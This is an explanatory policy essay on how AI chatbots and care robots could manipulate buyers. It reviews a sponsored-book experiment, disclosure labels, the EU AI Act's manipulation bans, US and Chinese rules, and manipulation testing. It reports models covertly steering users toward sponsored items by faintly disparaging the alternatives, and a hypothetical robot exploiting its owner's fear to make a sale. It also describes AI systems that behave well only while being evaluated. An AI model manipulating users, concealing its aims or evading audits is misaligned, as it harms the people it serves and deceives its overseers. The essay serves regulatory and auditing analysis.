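*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a paid-for recommendation works and whether buyers notice it. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time a model searched the catalogue, it got five books that matched the request, and the researchers' software picked one at random to be "sponsored". Someone who chose at random would therefore get a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

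| How the seller promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

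The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. People who noticed no bias scored zero, which explains most of the low scores. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding it, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias, but 80% of the books those people named really were promoted.

Hiding the aim made the persuasion about half as effective. Sponsored books did 41 points better than chance with open persuasion and 21 points better with hidden persuasion. An advertiser might still accept the smaller effect if it meant fewer complaints.

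The models promoted sponsored books partly by describing the others less favorably. They added doubts or warnings to descriptions of unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to those of sponsored books, and wrote about 67 more words about each sponsored book. Readers chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of these one-sided doubts or with flatter descriptions of the alternatives. Tailoring the description to the reader was less strongly associated with a sponsored choice. Because the models chose their own tactics, these associations don't show what caused the choices, but they do suggest that a robot could sell one monitoring plan by describing the other four with slightly less enthusiasm.

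Every book in the experiment roughly matched what the participant had asked for, so those the chatbot steered lost little. Participants could also swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The chatbots therefore changed which book people picked without making them value it more. By analogy, a care robot might easily steer its owner towards one of five similar plans, but the experiment is much weaker evidence on whether it could sell a plan to someone who didn't want one.

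### What a label leaves out

People chose sponsored books 5.7 points less often with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a cut of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Salvi and colleagues also ran the version with labels a few weeks after the version without them, so the two groups may have differed slightly. The labels may have helped modestly, but even with a 12-point cut, people would still choose sponsored books much more often than they would by chance.

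One reason may be that the label marked the promoted book, while much of the steering was in the faint praise for the others. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A disclosure that compares the options might be more useful, though nobody has tested one with a robot. It could state, for example, that the manufacturer earns a commission on this plan and that two cheaper ones cover the same things.

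A label that identifies the speaker as an AI is an even weaker restraint. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read short arguments about policies such as salaries for college athletes. The arguments moved support by almost 10 points on average, whether they were labelled as written by an AI or a human expert, or had no label. Among those who saw a label, 92% believed it. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label, but the data are from 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

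The EU nevertheless relies partly on this kind of disclosure. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, says the AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They include making sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This adds little for the owner of a metal robot, who can already tell that it is an AI but can't see whether it has been given a sales target.

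*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, recommends disclosure of paid content but opposes bans on targeted advertising. This would leave companies and their customers more freedom than bans would. The book experiment raises a problem for this position, because a measure similar to disclosure failed there.

### The European ban on manipulation

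The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban reaches private homes because it covers selling or supplying an AI system as well as using one. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a case has to meet four conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
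3. These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, or aim to do so.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It has the same requirement of significant harm.

Neither ban requires a human to have intended the manipulation. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from people's feedback. The manufacturer of the robot that learns to discourage visitors therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody planned this behavior. However, incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the company took proper precautions.

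The care robot's story about a fall is a borderline case. The story might be true, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a lawyers' commentary, stresses that a banned practice has to go beyond "lawful persuasion". Telling the story because the robot has detected fear in its owner's voice looks more like exploitation. Harm is harder to establish, because a monthly fee may be a small loss. The European Commission advises regulators to consider how long the harm lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A year of bad nights caused by frightening stories might well qualify as psychological harm.

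The guidelines give the example of a robot for old people that forces them to do things against their will, which could seriously damage their mental health. They add that the ban does not affect ordinary assistive robots, so one that keeps reminding its owner to take her tablets is probably not banned. The list of protected vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. A robot that exploited a lonely man of 45 who was neither disabled nor poor would therefore be prohibited only if it broke the general ban on manipulation.

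Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a violation earns the company $G$ and the fine is $F$, a company that cares only about money will break the law unless its chance $p$ of paying the fine satisfies

$$p > \frac{G}{F}$$

Suppose a manufacturer with a turnover of €1 billion expects to earn €10 million from frightening its customers. The largest possible fine, €70 million, would deter it financially only if it expected at least a one-in-seven chance of paying it. People rarely complain about influence they haven't noticed, and few readers noticed it in the book experiment. Effective enforcement would therefore depend on regulators investigating without waiting for complaints.

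Older consumer law may protect the owner better. Under EU rules on unfair commercial practices, a regulator has to show only that an unfair practice was likely to lead an average consumer into a purchase she wouldn't otherwise have made. The regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm, or that any customer actually changed her mind. These rules suit the monitoring plan much better, but they don't address a robot that keeps its owner away from her friends without selling her anything.

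### Emotion recognition at home

The AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with an exception for medical and safety uses such as therapy. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a German regulator's guide, explains that the ban addresses the imbalance of power between employers and workers or between schools and pupils. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover a robot that works out from its owner's words that she is frightened. The guide also excludes physical states such as fatigue, so the ban doesn't cover a robot that detects tiredness, even though this may be the most useful thing for a dishonest seller to know.

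A carer who visits the owner's home is at work there, so a robot that read the carer's mood could arguably fall under the ban. But the same robot could lawfully read the mood of the woman it looks after.

Emotion recognition that the ban allows usually counts as high-risk and so carries duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if they are meant for public authorities. A manufacturer that starts selling its care robot in 2027 might therefore avoid the duties for years, though frequent software updates could make that hard.

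### Between robot rules and AI rules

European machinery law covers many robots' physical safety, and the amendment changed how AI rules apply to them. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to machinery law, due to apply by 2 August 2028. These concern AI that performs a safety function in a machine, or is itself the machine, so they should help prevent accidents such as a robot dropping its owner in the bath. The European Union excludes software that only assists users or adds convenience from this category, unless its failure would endanger someone. A separate program that talks about monitoring plans would probably be excluded. It is less clear whether the exclusion would apply to a single model that both talks to the owner and controls the arms that lift her.

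Perlo and colleagues wrote before this change, but it doesn't obviously close several gaps they identified. They doubt that laboratories which test materials and locking mechanisms can evaluate a robot that reasons and moves freely around homes. Few tests exist for such robots, and no law requires these tests. Record-keeping rules were inconsistent, with machinery law requiring companies to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year and the AI Act requiring at least six months. Perlo and colleagues also found a significant lack of rules on human attachment to machines in the United States, the EU and the UK, the three places they examined.

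Perlo and colleagues propose that robots carry a "black box" to record what their sensors detected in the minutes before an accident. This would help explain a fall but would reveal little about persuasion, which might take weeks. A longer record would be better evidence against the manufacturer, but it would also contain weeks of the owner's private life. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that even a short record gives intruders more to steal.

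### Rules in the United States and China

American states have written laws for companion chatbots, mostly because of cases in which users harmed themselves. California's, which took effect in January 2026, covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts simple voice assistants, but only if they neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A care robot that remembered its owner's stories would probably count as a companion. Its operator would have to disclose that it was artificial if a reasonable person might be misled, and would need a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

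New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users and a reminder every three hours that the companion isn't human. Its definition mentions emotion recognition, so it seems to cover home robots too. Neither law was written to stop a company from using an old woman's fear to sell her something, and the reminders would do little to help her, since she probably already knows her robot isn't human.

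Even these protections face opposition. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* describes President Trump's attempt to ban states from regulating AI by executive order. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Moving Into Physical Products and Out of Regulatory Reach* reports that COPPA 2.0, a bill in the US Congress, would ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers up to 16. The ban would not protect elderly people. The article also suggests that AI in toys and household devices could become full agents with memories, turning everyday objects into companions.

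Lawsuits are another restraint. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, settled a case brought by a Florida mother whose son had killed himself after using a chatbot. A settlement doesn't establish who was legally responsible, but it can make a manufacturer and its insurers more careful.

Bernstein would treat companion bots like unsafe products. She argues that the proposed "bans" are really recalls, which would take the bots off the market until their makers redesigned them to meet safety standards. The idea suits robots, since recalls of physical products are familiar. But the proposals she defends focus on children. A recall could also hurt owners who rely on their robots, especially those with no other help getting out of bed.

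In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. These would include a talking robot offered to the public. The draft prohibited companies from manipulating users emotionally into unreasonable decisions and barred services from imitating an old person's relatives. It also called for a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft addressed the care robot's situation more directly than the American laws, because it dealt with both old people and emotional pressure. Regulators can change a draft before it takes effect, so it shows what they were trying to prevent, but not necessarily what companies must now do.

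### A ban on using reactions to persuade

In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Rosenberg proposes that regulators at least ban AI systems from using people's real-time verbal and emotional reactions to persuade them. Under that ban, the care robot in the invented example would have kept explaining the cost, which had a 17% chance of making a sale, instead of switching to the story about a fall, which had a 28% chance.

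The main objection to Rosenberg's position is that a robot needs the same signals to be kind and safe. For example, it needs to notice if someone flinches when it lifts them. Rosenberg could reply that he objects only to persuasion. But encouraging a stroke patient to walk as far as the window is also persuasion, and a good nurse would do it partly by watching the patient's face.

The word "verbal" causes a further problem. If the owner said the plan was too expensive, the robot could not use her objection to suggest a cheaper one. A ban that covered only faces, voices and pulses would avoid this, but it would leave much of the proven danger in place, because the AI that beat champion debaters used only text.

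A ban based on purpose seems more workable. The robot could use any reaction to keep its owner safe or comfortable, but the software that sells things would get no estimate of her feelings. Salvi and colleagues suggest a related rule that companies keep shopping assistants' recommendations separate from commercial goals. A ban based on purpose would still let a health service use the owner's reactions when encouraging her to take her tablets. It could also be abused, because a manufacturer could describe its monitoring plan as health advice, sometimes accurately. A stricter rule would prohibit the maker of a care robot from earning anything from its recommendations.

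### How developers test for manipulation

AI developers can test a model for manipulation before it is put in a robot. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, manipulative cues did not reliably predict whether manipulation succeeded. A test that only counted cues could therefore fail a model that uses many cues with little effect and pass one that manipulates people effectively with few. Developers also need to measure whether people change their minds.

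According to the training company AI CERTs, Google DeepMind has added a harmful manipulation level to the framework it uses to manage severe risks. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, and so cause harm on a severe scale. The company should then review whether its safeguards are strong enough for release. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks in April 2025, saying it would instead handle the problem through rules for its models and users and by investigating misuse.

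In 2024 OpenAI found that spoken conversations with GPT-4o changed political opinions about 65% as much as conversations with people did. That model is old, and text models have since overtaken experts. Neither company bases its published threshold on tests with a robot that watches its listener's face, let alone one that has lived with that person for a year.

A high threshold might cover a model that could swing an election, but a care robot that sold unnecessary plans to a few thousand old people would probably fall far below it. The developer of the robot's model may not even know that the robot has a sales target, because the robot's manufacturer writes the instructions.

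Someone would therefore have to test the finished robot with those instructions in place. An auditor could have software play it the same conversation about the monitoring plan in a calm voice and in a frightened one, then count how often it responded with the story about a fall. No one would have to be frightened for the test. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, about 680 runs with each voice would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

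A robot might also behave well only during the audit. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesirable behaviour and resumes it afterwards. A manufacturer could cheat more simply by changing the robot's instructions after the audit. Auditors would therefore need to check robots already in people's homes, with their owners' permission, and repeat the test after major updates.
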